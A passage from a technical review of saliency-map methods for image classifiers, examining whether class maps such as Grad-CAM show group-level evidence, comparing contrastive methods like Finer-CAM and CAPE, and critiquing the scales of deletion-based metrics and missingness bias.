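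To avoid these problems, Park, Wang and Yu reorganised ImageNet into ImageNet-3L, which has three levels with 20, 127 and 505 categories. The Siberian husky now belongs to "spitz dog", which belongs to "dog", and "dog" is at the same level as "bird" and "vehicle". But ImageNet-3L leaves out almost half of the original 1,000 classes. No one appears to have repeated the localisation experiment on it, though doing so would be a fairer test of whether training on "dog" changes the map.

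### An early attempt with clustered classes

Before iNatLoc500, Huang, Meng and colleagues trained classifiers on groups of classes and merged the classifiers' maps (*Class Activation Map generation by Multiple Level Class Grouping and Orthogonal Constraint*, 2019). They used the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with outlines of the objects, and derived the groups from the network itself.

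1. Train a classifier on all 20 classes. Describe each class by its weights in the last layer.
2. Sort the classes into 12 clusters with similar weights, and train a new classifier with the clusters as its labels.
3. Repeat the process with the new classifier's weights to get 8 clusters, then 5.
4. For a photograph of a cat, make one map with each of the four classifiers, using whichever cluster contains "cat". Add the average of the three cluster maps to the original cat map and subtract the map of the other classes.

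In their example, the map for "cat" among 20 classes marked mainly the head, while the map for "cat or dog" among 8 clusters marked both the head and the body. This makes sense because a network that doesn't have to tell cats from dogs can use the body features they have in common.

The overlap between the merged map and the true outline, on photographs not used for training, rose from 23.6% with one classifier to 26.0% with all four. About half of this gain came from separately training each classifier as two branches with a penalty for similar features, since clustering alone gave 25.0%. Adding a fifth classifier with only two clusters lowered the overlap to 25.5%, a small decline like the one at the phylum level.

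The merged map can help find an object, but it is hard to interpret as an explanation. It combines evidence from four separately trained classifiers, so no single network produced the decision it seems to explain.

### Coarse and fine outputs in one network

A hierarchical classifier avoids part of this difficulty by having outputs for both "dog" and "husky". If this is the classifier in use, a map of its "dog" output explains the right model. But the two outputs can depend on different parts of the photograph and can even contradict each other.

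In *Visually Consistent Hierarchical Image Classification*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an earlier network, FGN, on Entity-30, a version of ImageNet from *BREEDS* with 30 superclasses and 120 fine classes. They compared the Grad-CAM maps of the two levels using an overlap score, which measures how far the active regions coincide, and a correlation of the maps' values where both are active.

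| Coarse prediction | Fine prediction | Example | Overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Coarse map on a whole bird, fine map on its leg | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Right | Wrong | Coarse map on a chimpanzee, fine map misses its details | 0.25 | −0.02 |
| Wrong | Right | Coarse map on a bicycle, fine map on a feather boa | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Maps on areas that don't match | 0.37 | 0.35 |

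Park, Zhang and colleagues infer that mistakes often result from a mismatch between the regions. But mistakes could also cause the mismatch, since the maps will naturally mark different objects once one output predicts "motor vehicle" and the other "feather boa". The scores also vary a lot within each row, with standard deviations of about 0.4 for most of the correlations. The first row is the most interesting for group-level explanations because the regions overlap only partly even when both predictions are right, so the evidence for a superclass in such a network isn't simply the evidence for the class.

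Their own method, H-CAST, ties the two levels together through segments of the image.

1. A program divides the photograph into 196 superpixels, which are small connected regions of similar colour.
2. A transformer, a network that relates the regions to one another, merges similar ones in stages, into 64, 32, 16 and finally 8 segments.
3. The fine output uses features from an earlier stage, with small segments, and the coarse output uses features from a later stage, with large ones.
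4. Training minimises the usual loss at each level plus a "tree-path" loss. This puts the outputs of all levels into one softmax and compares the result with a target that divides the probability equally among the correct labels. With two levels, "husky" and "dog" get a half each.

A bird's beak, wings and tail might be separate segments at the fine stage and a single segment at the coarse stage. Each coarse segment consists of fine ones, so the two outputs use nested regions. They could still rely on different parts of the image, for example if the coarse output gave most weight to a bicycle and the fine output to a feather boa.

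The evidence that H-CAST's levels match is mainly example images. In a photograph of a snake, attention at an earlier stage concentrates on the head and parts of the body, and at a later stage it covers the whole body. Unlike the Grad-CAM maps in the table, these attention maps have no target class. The later stage also uses larger segments, so some of the broadening is due to the model's design. The broadening is therefore weak evidence that recognising "snake" requires seeing more of the animal than recognising one species.

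The classification results are clearer. The table gives the percentage of photographs classified correctly at every level. HRN is another earlier hierarchical network, and "separate networks" means one network per level, each with an architecture like H-CAST's.

| Dataset (superclasses and classes) | FGN | HRN | Separate networks | H-CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 (17 and 34) | 63.8 | 79.2 | 78.8 | 85.1 |
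| Non-Living-26 (26 and 52) | 60.8 | 76.3 | 76.2 | 82.7 |
| Entity-13 (13 and 130) | 74.2 | 81.4 | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| Entity-30 (30 and 120) | 68.5 | 79.9 | – | 84.8 |

The table omits the published figures for separate networks on Entity-30 because they are the same as those for H-CAST on Non-Living-26, probably by mistake. HRN did better on two smaller datasets, with 84.2% against 83.3% on CUB and 91.4% against 83.7% on FGVC-Aircraft, but it used larger images and more than three times as many parameters.

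The separate networks also give the most direct evidence for the reply at the start of this section. In 9% to 12% of the photographs, depending on the dataset, the superclass network and the class network gave answers that contradict each other under the taxonomy, such as "cat" and "husky". In those photographs, a map from the superclass network would explain a different answer from the one the user asked about. H-CAST reduced the contradictions to between 2% and 5%, whereas FGN had 9% to 16%. For a flat classifier already in use, a map of the group probability p_G is the better choice, and a retrained network is useful mainly for comparison.

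Training such a network requires labels at every level. Park, Wang and Yu removed labels from a dataset of 10,000 species until only 22.5% of the images were labeled at all three levels. The share of images that H-CAST classified correctly at every level fell from 64.9% to 25.6%.

### Maps that match or differ by design

Several recent hierarchical models also produce a map for each level, but some of them control during training how the maps relate. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, describe HIL-CBM, which first scores an image on concepts that people can read, such as "has fur", and then predicts a label from these scores. It has one set of concepts for broad categories and another for narrow ones. Its training loss is

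L = L_concept + λ ‖M_coarse − M_fine‖²

where L_concept measures how well the scores fit the concepts, and M_coarse and M_fine are Grad-CAM maps for the two sets. The second term penalises any difference between the maps. If a user finds that the maps for "dog" and "border collie" mark the same region, this is what the training rewarded, and it isn't evidence that the two categories naturally depend on the same features.

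*Cross-Hierarchical Bidirectional Consistency Learning for Fine-Grained Visual Classification* (2025) does the opposite. Its network uses an attention mask at each level and strengthens the part of the fine mask that the coarse mask doesn't account for:

M′_fine = M_fine + α (M_fine − β M_coarse)

Here β scales the coarse mask to match the fine one as closely as possible. Suppose the coarse mask is 1 on a dog's face and body, and the fine mask is 1 on the face and 0.2 on the body. Then β is 0.6, and with α = 1 the new fine mask is 1.4 on the face and −0.2 on the body. The fine level now appears to depend on the face alone, largely because the formula removed what the two levels had in common.

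*EnGraf-Net* (2025) shows Grad-CAM maps for a branch trained on fine labels, a branch trained on coarse labels and a third "graft" branch. The fine branch's map stays on the object, while the graft branch's map also includes the surroundings. Because the model combines the features of all three branches, a map from any one of them leaves out evidence that the whole network uses.

Even a faithful map of the coarse output can mislead a user who doesn't check the predictions. Park, Wang and Yu show a photograph of a person with a saxophone, which one of their models labelled "clothing" at the coarse level and "saxophone" at the fine level. The saliency map highlighted the person's shoulder. A user who thought the map explained "musical instrument", the correct superclass, would conclude that the model recognises instruments by shoulders, although its coarse prediction was "clothing".

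## Whether ordinary class maps already show the group

The methods so far assume that a map for "husky" differs from a map for "dog". Elisha and colleagues do too, describing class-level methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, as isolating the features specific to one class. In *Finer-CAM*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) argue nearly the opposite. They say that CAM methods mark everything that raises a class's logit, including whatever also raises the logits of similar classes, and that the small details separating those classes get lost. If they are right, a map for "husky" is largely a map for "dog", and making a map specific to huskies takes extra work.

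In their main example, a photograph of a blue grosbeak, the Grad-CAM map for blue grosbeak is nearly identical to the map for grandala, another blue bird. Both maps centre on the blue body, although the two species differ mainly in wing colour. CWOX started from the same observation about screwdrivers and syringes.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Grad-CAM can separate a cat from a dog in the same photograph because the evidence for the two classes is in different places. This doesn't show that it can separate two breeds that could both describe the same animal. What Elisha and colleagues do also fits the claim they seem to contradict, since they use an ordinary Grad-CAM map to answer "why sports car?" but a contrastive version to answer "why sports car and not convertible?"

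### Why similar classes get similar maps

In many networks, the last convolutional layer's feature maps are averaged over the image and go straight into a linear classifier. Grad-CAM's weight for each feature map is then proportional to the classifier's own weight for that feature. Up to a constant, the map for class c before the ReLU is

Σ_k w_k^c A^k

where w_k^c is the classifier's weight for feature k and class c. The feature maps A^k are the same for every class, so two class maps can differ only through the weights.

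Zhang and colleagues compared the weight vectors of different classes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was low, but each class tended to have very similar weights to a few other classes. These classifiers used fixed features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, so the similarities may differ in networks trained end to end on the classes.

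Training naturally gives related classes similar weights. An ImageNet classifier has to distinguish huskies from teapots and cars as well as from malamutes. Features of a large furry animal help with most of these distinctions, so they get high weights for both the husky and malamute classes. Only the difference between the two weight vectors affects the choice between husky and malamute, and this difference can be small.

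### Subtracting the similar classes

Finer-CAM keeps the Grad-CAM procedure and changes its target.

1. Take the logit y_c of the target class and choose the three most similar classes. In one of the experiments, these are the classes that the classifier ranks second, third and fourth.
2. For each similar class d, compute the gradient of y_c − γ y_d with respect to the feature maps. The number γ sets the strength of the comparison and is normally 0.6.
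3. Average the gradient over each feature map, as in Grad-CAM. The new weight is α_k^c − γ α_k^d, the target's Grad-CAM weight minus a share of the similar class's weight.
4. Average the three resulting maps and apply the ReLU.

The method needs no photograph of the similar class, because the classifier's weights contain everything it uses. To see the effect of γ, suppose a photograph shows a husky in the snow and the maps before the ReLU have these invented values:

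| Target | Face | Body | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Malamute | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Husky − 0.6 × malamute | 1.16 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Husky − malamute | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The body and the snow support both breeds equally, so a full subtraction removes them. By default, Finer-CAM subtracts only 0.6 of the other breed's score, so its map keeps 40% of this shared evidence. The difference y_c − 0.6 y_d equals 0.4 y_c + 0.6 (y_c − y_d), a mixture of the ordinary class map and a full contrast.

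Zhang and colleagues measure success by the relative drop. They mask the 5% of pixels that a map ranks highest, then subtract the drop in the most similar class's probability from the drop in the target's. A high value is meant to show that the map found evidence that distinguishes the two classes. The table combines results from the *Finer-CAM* paper and its supplement. For the ordinary deletion test, lower values are better.

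| Dataset | Relative drop, Grad-CAM | Relative drop, Finer-CAM | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, Finer-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds-525 | 0.174 | 0.192 | 0.079 | 0.076 |
| CUB (birds) | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Cars | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| FishVista (fish) | 0.177 | 0.193 | 0.037 | 0.039 |
| Aircraft | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.039 | 0.039 |

The relative drop rises on every dataset, but only by 9% to 16%. The ordinary maps already produce most of the drop, which suggests that their top pixels include many of the distinguishing details. If so, CAM highlights many of these details but doesn't set them apart from the rest of the bird.

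However, the relative drop can be large even when a map highlights only evidence shared by both classes. Suppose the target has a probability of 80% and its closest rival 5%. Masking the shared evidence could bring both probabilities to zero, which would give a relative drop of 75 points. The table therefore supports Finer-CAM as an improvement but can't show how much of an ordinary map is shared evidence.

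The subtraction can also use a whole group as its reference. CLIP can score an image against any phrase, so it can score "bird" directly, without combining scores for individual species. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a map of "red epaulets", the red patches on a bird's shoulders, Grad-CAM responded only weakly. After they subtracted the score for "bird", the map highlighted the patches.

### Weighting the rivals by their probability

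Finer-CAM gives its three rivals equal weight and ignores all other classes. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, use every class and weight each by how strongly it competes. If φ^t is the map for the logit of class t, their contrastive map is

φ^t − Σ_{s≠t} α_s φ^s, with α_s = exp(y_s) / Σ_{k≠t} exp(y_k)

The weights α_s are the softmax probabilities of the other classes, computed without the target class. For gradients, and for Grad-CAM without its ReLU, the result is a rescaled map of the target's probability, so one backward pass is enough to compute it.

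Wang and Wang compare this with two simpler contrasts. Subtracting the mean of all the other classes' maps changes almost nothing, because the many unrelated classes largely cancel out. Subtracting only the strongest rival's map makes the maps of the top two classes exact opposites and leaves out the third. In one photograph, a bird's head supported both the most probable class, groove-billed ani, and the third, shiny cowbird. The weighted map showed that the head favoured the cowbird, but the single-rival map did not.

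Two of their experiments bear on the dispute. In one, they made tiny changes to ImageNet photographs in the direction given by a gradient map. Following the gradient of a class's logit raised the logit, but the class's probability and the network's accuracy didn't rise to match. Following the weighted contrast raised both the probability and the accuracy. We would expect this if much of the evidence for a class also supports competing classes.

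The other experiment used photographs in which the second most probable class had a probability above 10%. They kept only the regions that counted in favour of this runner-up, blurred everything else, and ran the classifier again. The table shows the runner-up's average share of the top two classes' combined probability when the regions were chosen with Grad-CAM.

| Dataset | Original photograph | Ordinary map | Weighted contrast |
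|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 29.0% | 40.6% | 77.6% |
| Aircraft | 30.7% | 61.7% | 82.6% |
| Food | 28.6% | 66.9% | 88.8% |
| Flowers | 28.5% | 53.9% | 80.5% |
| Cars | 27.9% | 55.2% | 83.0% |

On CUB, the regions that the ordinary map marks for the runner-up still favour the other species, which is the clearest support for Zhang and colleagues. On the other four datasets, the marked regions favour the runner-up, so the ordinary map must contain some evidence specific to it. Ordinary class maps evidently mix shared and distinguishing evidence, in proportions that vary between datasets.

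In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge repeated both experiments on a subset of the data and got similar results. On CUB, the runner-up's share rose from 28.8% to 46.1% with the ordinary map and to 75.9% with the weighted one. They had to correct an equation and learn from Wang and Wang that the limit on the pixel changes had been three times the published value. Their heatmaps looked different from the published ones, with much larger negative areas. They also point out that using the softmax output was not new, so the main contribution is explaining what this choice does.

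Part of the disagreement over class maps comes from whether a map explains the logit or the probability. Wang and Wang conclude that logit maps locate the object better, while probability maps concentrate on the contrast among classes. Elisha and colleagues' description therefore fits probability maps better than the logit maps that Grad-CAM usually produces.

### Maps that can be compared between classes

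Comparing ordinary husky and malamute maps by eye doesn't work well for finding the evidence that distinguishes the two breeds, because after rescaling the same colour can stand for different amounts of evidence in each map. *CAPE* (Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues, 2024) replaces the classifier's last step so that the values in both maps share one scale.

1. Compute the ordinary CAM value M_ijc for every cell (i, j) and class c, including the classifier's constant term.
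2. Apply softmax over the classes in each cell, which gives the cell its own class probabilities.
3. Average the CAM values over all classes in each cell and apply softmax over the cells. This gives each cell a weight, and the weights add up to one.
4. Multiply the two results. The products for a class add up to its predicted probability.

CAPE has the same structure as CALM, except that it takes the cell weights from the existing CAM values instead of a separate layer. Adding the CAPE maps of all the dog breeds would likewise give an exact map of the model's group probability for "dog".

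In one example, CAPE gives a photograph probabilities of 12.8% for Siberian husky and 10.9% for Alaskan malamute. Subtracting one class's map from the other's splits the 1.9-percentage-point difference among the map's cells. One cell contributes 2.3 points in favour of the husky, and another contributes 1.9 points in favour of the malamute.

Chowdhury and colleagues also measured how much the maps of the two most probable classes overlap. They counted a cell as part of a map if its value was more than 20% of the map's maximum, then divided the area shared by both maps by the total area covered by either. For ordinary CAM, the overlap was 84.4% on ImageNet and 75.9% on CUB. For CAPE layers fitted to existing classifiers, it was 11.0% and 13.4%.

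The CAM figures are the most direct measurement of the similarity that Zhang and colleagues describe, but the low threshold inflates them. In the snow example, every region exceeds 20% of the maximum in both breeds' maps, so the overlap would be 100% even though the face counts for less in the malamute map. The CAPE figures are low partly because the exponential in the softmax exaggerates differences between values.

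The same table gives Grad-CAM an overlap of exactly 100.0% on every dataset, which is hard to believe. Grad-CAM and CAM should produce the same map in a network of this type, so their overlaps should match. The program may have computed both Grad-CAM maps for the same class.

The third dataset has only two classes, white blood cells from leukaemia patients and from healthy people, and their CAMs overlapped by 0.1%. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that classifiers with few classes are more likely to discard features that don't distinguish between them. This fits the nearly constant sum of the classes' weights during training. With two classes, a weight that rises for one must fall for the other, so the two maps are nearly opposite. With 1,000 classes, the weights for husky and malamute can rise together while those for other classes fall.

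The amount of shared evidence in a class map therefore depends on what else the network has learned to recognise. In a network trained only on birds, a feature common to all species can't get a high weight for every species. A species map from such a network can show what the species shares with similar birds, but little of what it shares with all birds.

CAPE has the same main limitation as CALM. The CAPE classifier is less accurate than the original on ImageNet (74.4% compared with 76.1%), and the two disagree on some photographs. Chowdhury and colleagues warn against using CAPE's maps to explain the original classifier.

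### Bird pairs with known differences

Kim and colleagues used the descriptions of the species in CUB to build a test that, unlike these, checks a map against a known answer.

1. List the attributes of each species from a set of 312, such as a black crown or a particular bill shape.
2. For a pair of species A and B, find the attributes that only one of them has, and note which of seven body parts these belong to. Fish crow and Brandt's cormorant, for example, differ in the head and the wing.
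3. Keep the pairs that differ in at most three parts. There are 191.
4. In each photograph of either species, mark the pixels nearest to the differing parts. These are the correct answer.
5. Make a map for each species, subtract one from the other, drop the sign, and measure how well the result picks out the marked pixels.

The score is average precision, which is 100 for a map that ranks all the marked pixels above all the others.

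| Method | One part differs (31 pairs) | Two parts (64 pairs) | Three parts (96 pairs) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 10.0 | 13.7 | 15.3 | 13.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 12.0 | 15.1 | 17.3 | 15.7 |
| CAM | 24.1 | 28.3 | 32.2 | 29.6 |
| CALM, marginal likelihood | 23.6 | 26.7 | 28.8 | 27.3 |
| CALM, EM | 30.4 | 33.3 | 36.3 | 34.3 |

CAM did much better than the gradient methods but still missed most of the distinguishing evidence. In one example pair differing only in the head and wing, the difference between the two CAM maps highlighted neither part. This fits the view that the maps of similar species mark mostly the same features, since subtracting two nearly identical maps leaves little but noise. CALM's 4.7-point advantage shows that better maps can recover more of this evidence, although its score is also far from perfect.

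The rise in scores from left to right is less informative. A random map would score roughly the share of marked pixels, which grows with the number of differing parts, and the table has no random map for comparison.

The test may also underrate CAM. It scales the two CAM maps separately before subtracting them, which can create differences where the evidence is equal. Subtracting the logits first, as Finer-CAM does, might give a better result. The "correct" answer is only an estimate of what the network uses, and the network might use the background too.

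### What a contrastive map leaves out

The class a user chooses for comparison can change the map completely. Zhang and colleagues show a photograph of an Andean siskin, a small yellow bird whose ordinary map covers the neck and chest. When Finer-CAM compared the siskin with its three most similar classes in turn, it marked the wing, the head and the back. Each map may be correct for its own comparison, but none is the only explanation of "Andean siskin". On Birds-525, contrasting the target with the closest class raised the relative drop from 0.174 to 0.198, whereas contrasting it with the class ranked fourth left it at 0.174. The relative drop is measured using the closest class, so the first result partly follows from how the measure is defined.

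Contrast can also hide evidence that the model relied on. In the earlier example, snow raises the husky logit by 0.5 but disappears from the full contrast because it raises the malamute logit just as much. A user who wanted to know whether the network recognises huskies by their surroundings would not find out from the contrast. Zhang and colleagues present a similar effect as an advantage. In one of their photographs, Finer-CAM suppresses a beach that the ordinary map had highlighted, and they describe such background activation as noise. If the network uses the beach to recognise both species, the ordinary map shows this better.

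Results from CAPE suggest that shared regions matter to the prediction. Chowdhury and colleagues also propose μ-CAPE, a map that uses the values before the softmax and so restores the regions that similar classes share. When they kept only the parts of a CUB photograph that a map highlighted, the predicted class lost 22.2% of its probability on average with CAPE and 15.9% with μ-CAPE. On ImageNet the losses were 17.5% and 12.7%. Some of this difference may arise because μ-CAPE's maps cover more of the photograph. Unlike CAPE's values, μ-CAPE's also don't add up to the model's output.

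Finally, the weighted contrast may remove very little. Eriksson and colleagues found that it looks the same as the ordinary map when only one class has much probability. On CUB photographs in which the runner-up had less than 10%, keeping only the favourable regions left the top class with 98.1% using the ordinary map and 97.9% using the weighted one. They attribute the similarity to the many unlikely classes, whose maps cancel out when added.

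But a dominant class alone isn't enough to cause this, because the weights α_s depend only on how the remaining probability is divided. If a network gives 99.9% to husky and nearly all of the remaining 0.1% to malamute, the formula still subtracts almost the whole malamute map. Two confident husky predictions can therefore produce very different probability maps, only one of which includes the shared evidence.

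### When a class map can serve as a group map

The evidence so far mostly concerns pairs of similar classes rather than whole superclasses. Blue grosbeaks and grandalas both have blue bodies, but most birds aren't blue. If the maps for these two species are nearly identical, each is a reasonable map for "one of these blue birds" but could be a poor map for "bird". Similarly, a husky map that matches the malamute map may show a thick grey coat, which beagles don't have. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that class maps miss specific details than the claim that they are maps of a named superclass.

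The husky logit is exactly the sum of the group logit for "dog" and a within-group part, log p(husky | dog), so the gradient of the within-group part shows how much the husky and dog logit maps differ. If this gradient is close to zero compared with the husky logit map, the two maps are nearly the same. This happens when husky has almost all of the group's probability, although neither map then shows what dogs have in common. If malamute also has substantial probability, this gradient can be large, and the husky map then gives too much weight to the features that separate the two breeds.

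This reading also requires the map to target the husky's logit, since a map of its probability subtracts whatever the husky shares with competing classes. The network must also have learned classes outside the group, unlike one trained only on dog breeds.

A reader who has only a published heatmap usually can't check these conditions. The safest reading is that the map shows what raised the score of the named class, and that much of this may also have raised the scores of similar classes. Anyone with access to the network can compute a gradient map of the group's log-odds in one backward pass, so there is little reason to use the class map instead.

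## Whether a group is easier to explain than a class

Elisha and colleagues also conclude that groups are easier to explain than classes. In their experiments, maps for questions such as "why car?" scored higher than maps for questions such as "why sports car and not convertible?". They suggest that related classes share so many features that one is hard to separate from the others, while a broad category gives saliency methods more information to use. If they are right, group-level maps would be especially useful in fields such as medical imaging, where they expect broad categories to matter more.

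However, the scores they compare come from different metrics, so the gap may come from the metrics and not from the maps.

### Four metrics for four questions

All four metrics are versions of the deletion test. Black masks cover the top 10% of a map's pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. Each score is the area under a curve through these nine steps, computed from softmax probabilities.

Let A be the class that the network ranks first, G its WordNet group of n classes, and B the most probable of the other classes in G. Write p_c(α) for the probability of class c after masking a fraction α of the pixels, and p_c(0) for its probability in the original photograph. H is a rival group of m classes. The metrics are the areas under these quantities:

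- CCS, class against class: p_A(α) − p_B(α)
- CGC, class against its group: ½ [p_A(0) − p_A(α) + 1/(n−1) Σ_{k∈G, k≠A} (p_k(α) − p_k(0))]
- PGS, group alone: 1/n Σ_{k∈G} (p_k(0) − p_k(α))
- CGS, group against group: ½ [1/n Σ_{k∈G} (p_k(0) − p_k(α)) + 1/m Σ_{j∈H} (p_j(α) − p_j(0))]

Higher scores are better on all of these metrics. A map scores higher on CGC if masking lowers the probability of sports car and raises the average probability of the other cars. It scores higher on PGS if masking lowers the average probability of all the cars, and CGS adds the average rise in the probability of a rival group, such as trucks. Elisha and colleagues explain how they choose A, B and G, but not how they choose H.

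CCS instead uses a map of the evidence for B over A, so deleting the marked pixels should leave A well ahead. But CCS measures the size of A's lead, not how much deletion changes it. If A starts at 70% and B at 15%, deleting the pixels marked by a map of only empty sky keeps the lead at 55 points until all the sky is deleted. Such a map could get a high CCS without marking any evidence about either class.

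None of the four metrics evaluates explanations of a single class on its own, such as "why sports car?". For those, Elisha and colleagues report the ordinary deletion test in a separate table, where lower scores are better. Their claim therefore compares explaining a group with explaining what distinguishes similar classes. It doesn't compare "why dog?" with "why husky?", although a reader could easily take it that way.

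### The published scores

The study covers two convolutional networks, two vision transformers and photographs from ImageNet, COCO and PASCAL VOC. Its ten saliency methods are five for each type of network, with one method on both lists. These are the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Method | PGS | CGS | CCS | CGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 46.17 | 36.4 | 25.07 | 5.38 |
| Grad-CAM | 42.58 | 32.5 | 22.64 | 4.52 |
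| Score-CAM | 41.66 | 31.6 | 22.10 | 4.40 |
| SHAP | 33.16 | 26.9 | 15.91 | 3.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 27.64 | 23.5 | 13.48 | 2.68 |

Score-CAM uses a network's feature maps as masks, and SHAP estimates Shapley values. IIA extends Integrated Gradients by also integrating over the network's internal layers. Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2023) introduced IIA in *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions*, and three of them also worked on the new metrics. An independent test of IIA's lead would therefore be valuable, especially since Elisha and colleagues partly judge other metrics by how well IIA does on them. IIA came only third on CDROP, the older contrastive metric from the work on confusion clusters, and they take this as a sign that CDROP may be unreliable.

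The overlap in authorship matters less for the claim about groups, because the four scores fall in the same order for every method in the table. PGS is highest, followed by CGS, CCS and CGC, and PGS is between 8.6 and 10.3 times CGC. The scores on the other datasets are nearly identical. For example, Grad-CAM's PGS with ResNet-50 is 42.36 on COCO and 42.14 on VOC. The ratio could be this stable because groups are easier for every method to explain, but it would also be stable if the metrics had different scales.

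### How high each score can go

The printed formulas do give the metrics different scales. We can work out the highest possible value at a single masking step, given that every group has at least five classes:

| Metric | Best possible outcome | Ceiling | Grad-CAM's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | A has 100% and B has nothing | 1 | 22.64 |
| CGC | A falls from 100% to zero and the rest of its group gains it all | 0.625 | 4.52 |
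| PGS | The group falls from 100% to zero | 0.20 | 42.58 |
| CGS | The group falls from 100% to zero and the rival group gains it all | 0.20 | 32.5 |

The probabilities of a group's members add up to the group probability p_G, so PGS at each step is the drop in p_G divided by the number of classes in the group. Even a perfect map therefore can't score above 0.20 for a group of five, 0.10 for the ten cars, or 0.01 for a group of 100 dog breeds. As a result, when scores are averaged over many photographs, those from small groups count for more.

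The average over the nine steps can't be higher than the ceiling for one step, so if the table uses percentages, PGS should be at most 20, but Grad-CAM has 42.58. Trędowicz and colleagues compute the area differently, integrating the probability over the percentage of pixels removed, from 0 to 90, so a score can reach 90 instead of 1. Between 10% and 90%, their method would give PGS a ceiling of 16, which is still below 42.58. Adding up the nine steps as percentages would allow scores up to 180, and averaging them without dividing by the group size would allow scores up to 100. Elisha and colleagues don't say what scaling they used, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to get it from their code.

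The CGC scores are puzzling for the opposite reason. If 4.52 is an average percentage, the fall in A and the average rise of the other members add up to only 9 points. Grad-CAM has an ordinary deletion score of 14.73 on the same network and dataset in the separate table. If that is also an average percentage, a class that started at 80% would have lost about 65 points. The CGC map ranks the pixels differently, but most of the photograph is black by the last steps of both tests, so a change of 9 points is surprisingly small.

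Using the same factor for every column doesn't reconcile the table with the printed formulas. Since PGS is at most 0.20, CGC would be at most 0.20 × 4.52 / 42.58, or 0.021, and the combined change would be only about 4 points. This is our arithmetic, not a published finding, but it suggests that the table doesn't follow directly from the formulas. Even so, the ranking of the columns doesn't show which question is easier, because a CGC of 0.30 would be about half of its maximum, while a PGS of 0.15 would be at least three quarters of its maximum.

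### A photograph that masking has ruined

If the program left out every division by group size, all four metrics would have the same upper limit, but comparing them would still be misleading because the same damage would affect them differently.

For example, suppose a network gives a photograph 70% for sports car, 20% for the other nine cars together, 5% for a group of five trucks and 5% for everything else. After masking, it gives nearly 100% to "crossword puzzle". The scores at that step are:

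| Metric | Printed formula | Without dividing by group size |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0 | 0 |
| CGC | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| PGS | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| CGS | 0.04 | 0.43 |

In the last column, PGS is well ahead of CGS, and CGS is ahead of CGC, as in the published results. But these scores don't measure the quality of the map, since even a random map would get them if the masking ruined the photograph. PGS rises with any loss of probability from the group, wherever the probability goes. CGC and CGS also require particular other classes to gain probability, which is unlikely when the image is unrecognisable. Where CCS ranks depends on how early the masking damages the photograph, because CCS can be high while the photograph is still recognisable.

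Masking can do this kind of damage in practice. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs in several orders, including random order and least important first. ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was black, its predictions mostly had little similarity in WordNet to the original one. At seven of the nine steps used by Elisha and colleagues, more than a quarter of the image is masked.

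Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias. They also tested explanations from LIME, a masking method, by deleting the regions it ranked highest. With ResNet-50, deleting regions ranked by a random explanation changed the prediction about as quickly as deleting those ranked by LIME.

PGS must depend partly on which pixels are masked, since IIA scores 46.17 and Integrated Gradients only 27.64. Some of the difference may come from the shape of the masks, because a solid black block and the same number of scattered black pixels damage a photograph in different ways. Some may also come from real differences in what the maps mark. Without the score of a random ranking, we can't tell how much of Grad-CAM's 42.58 is due to the map and how much is due to the damage from masking.

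### Would other masks give the same answer?

Elisha and colleagues report that results were similar on all four metrics when they replaced the black pixels with blurring, noise or inpainting, which fills a hole with plausible texture. They don't publish these scores, so it is unclear how close the results were.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) found a much stronger effect in the ordinary deletion test. It compared more than 15 saliency methods on ResNet-50, using 11 ways of replacing pixels, and the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement.

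The same thing happens even in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel's value x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the results. Setting a pixel to zero removes w_i x_i from the output, so the best map under this test ranks pixels by that product, as Integrated Gradients does with a black baseline. Adding random noise to the pixel is also a reasonable test, but it changes the output by an amount that depends only on w_i, so the best map ranks pixels by the gradient alone.

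The two reports don't necessarily conflict. Elisha and colleagues compare only five methods per network, some with scores far apart, so the ranking is less likely to change than a ranking of 15. But finding similar trends under other masks wouldn't resolve the objection about ceilings, because the ceilings come from the formulas and are the same for every mask.

Picard and colleagues also offer some support for deletion. About 80% of the area under a deletion curve came from steps at which the image still resembled the training data. This support doesn't extend to PGS, which measures the drop in probability and therefore the area above the curve. Suppose p_G starts at 90% and falls to 60, 40, 25, 15, 10, 5, 3, 1 and 0% over nine steps. The first three steps contribute 79% of the area under the curve but only 22% of the drop summed over all nine steps. Most of the PGS score then comes from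 the later steps, when the photograph is largely black.

When two methods explain the same group in the same photograph, they start from the same p_G, so the difference between their PGS scores equals the difference between their deletion areas, apart from the sign and the division by n. The PGS column can therefore still compare methods, although the result depends on the choice of mask. The problem is much worse when comparing a group with a class, because that comparison depends on the size of the scores themselves.

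To reduce the damage, Jain and colleagues recommend vision transformers, which process an image as separate patches. When they left out the masked patches altogether, the network largely kept its original predictions. For networks that can't leave out patches, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, fit a linear correction to the logits so that predictions on masked inputs match those on the originals. They found the bias depends strongly on how much of the input is masked, so they recommend a separate correction for each level of masking.

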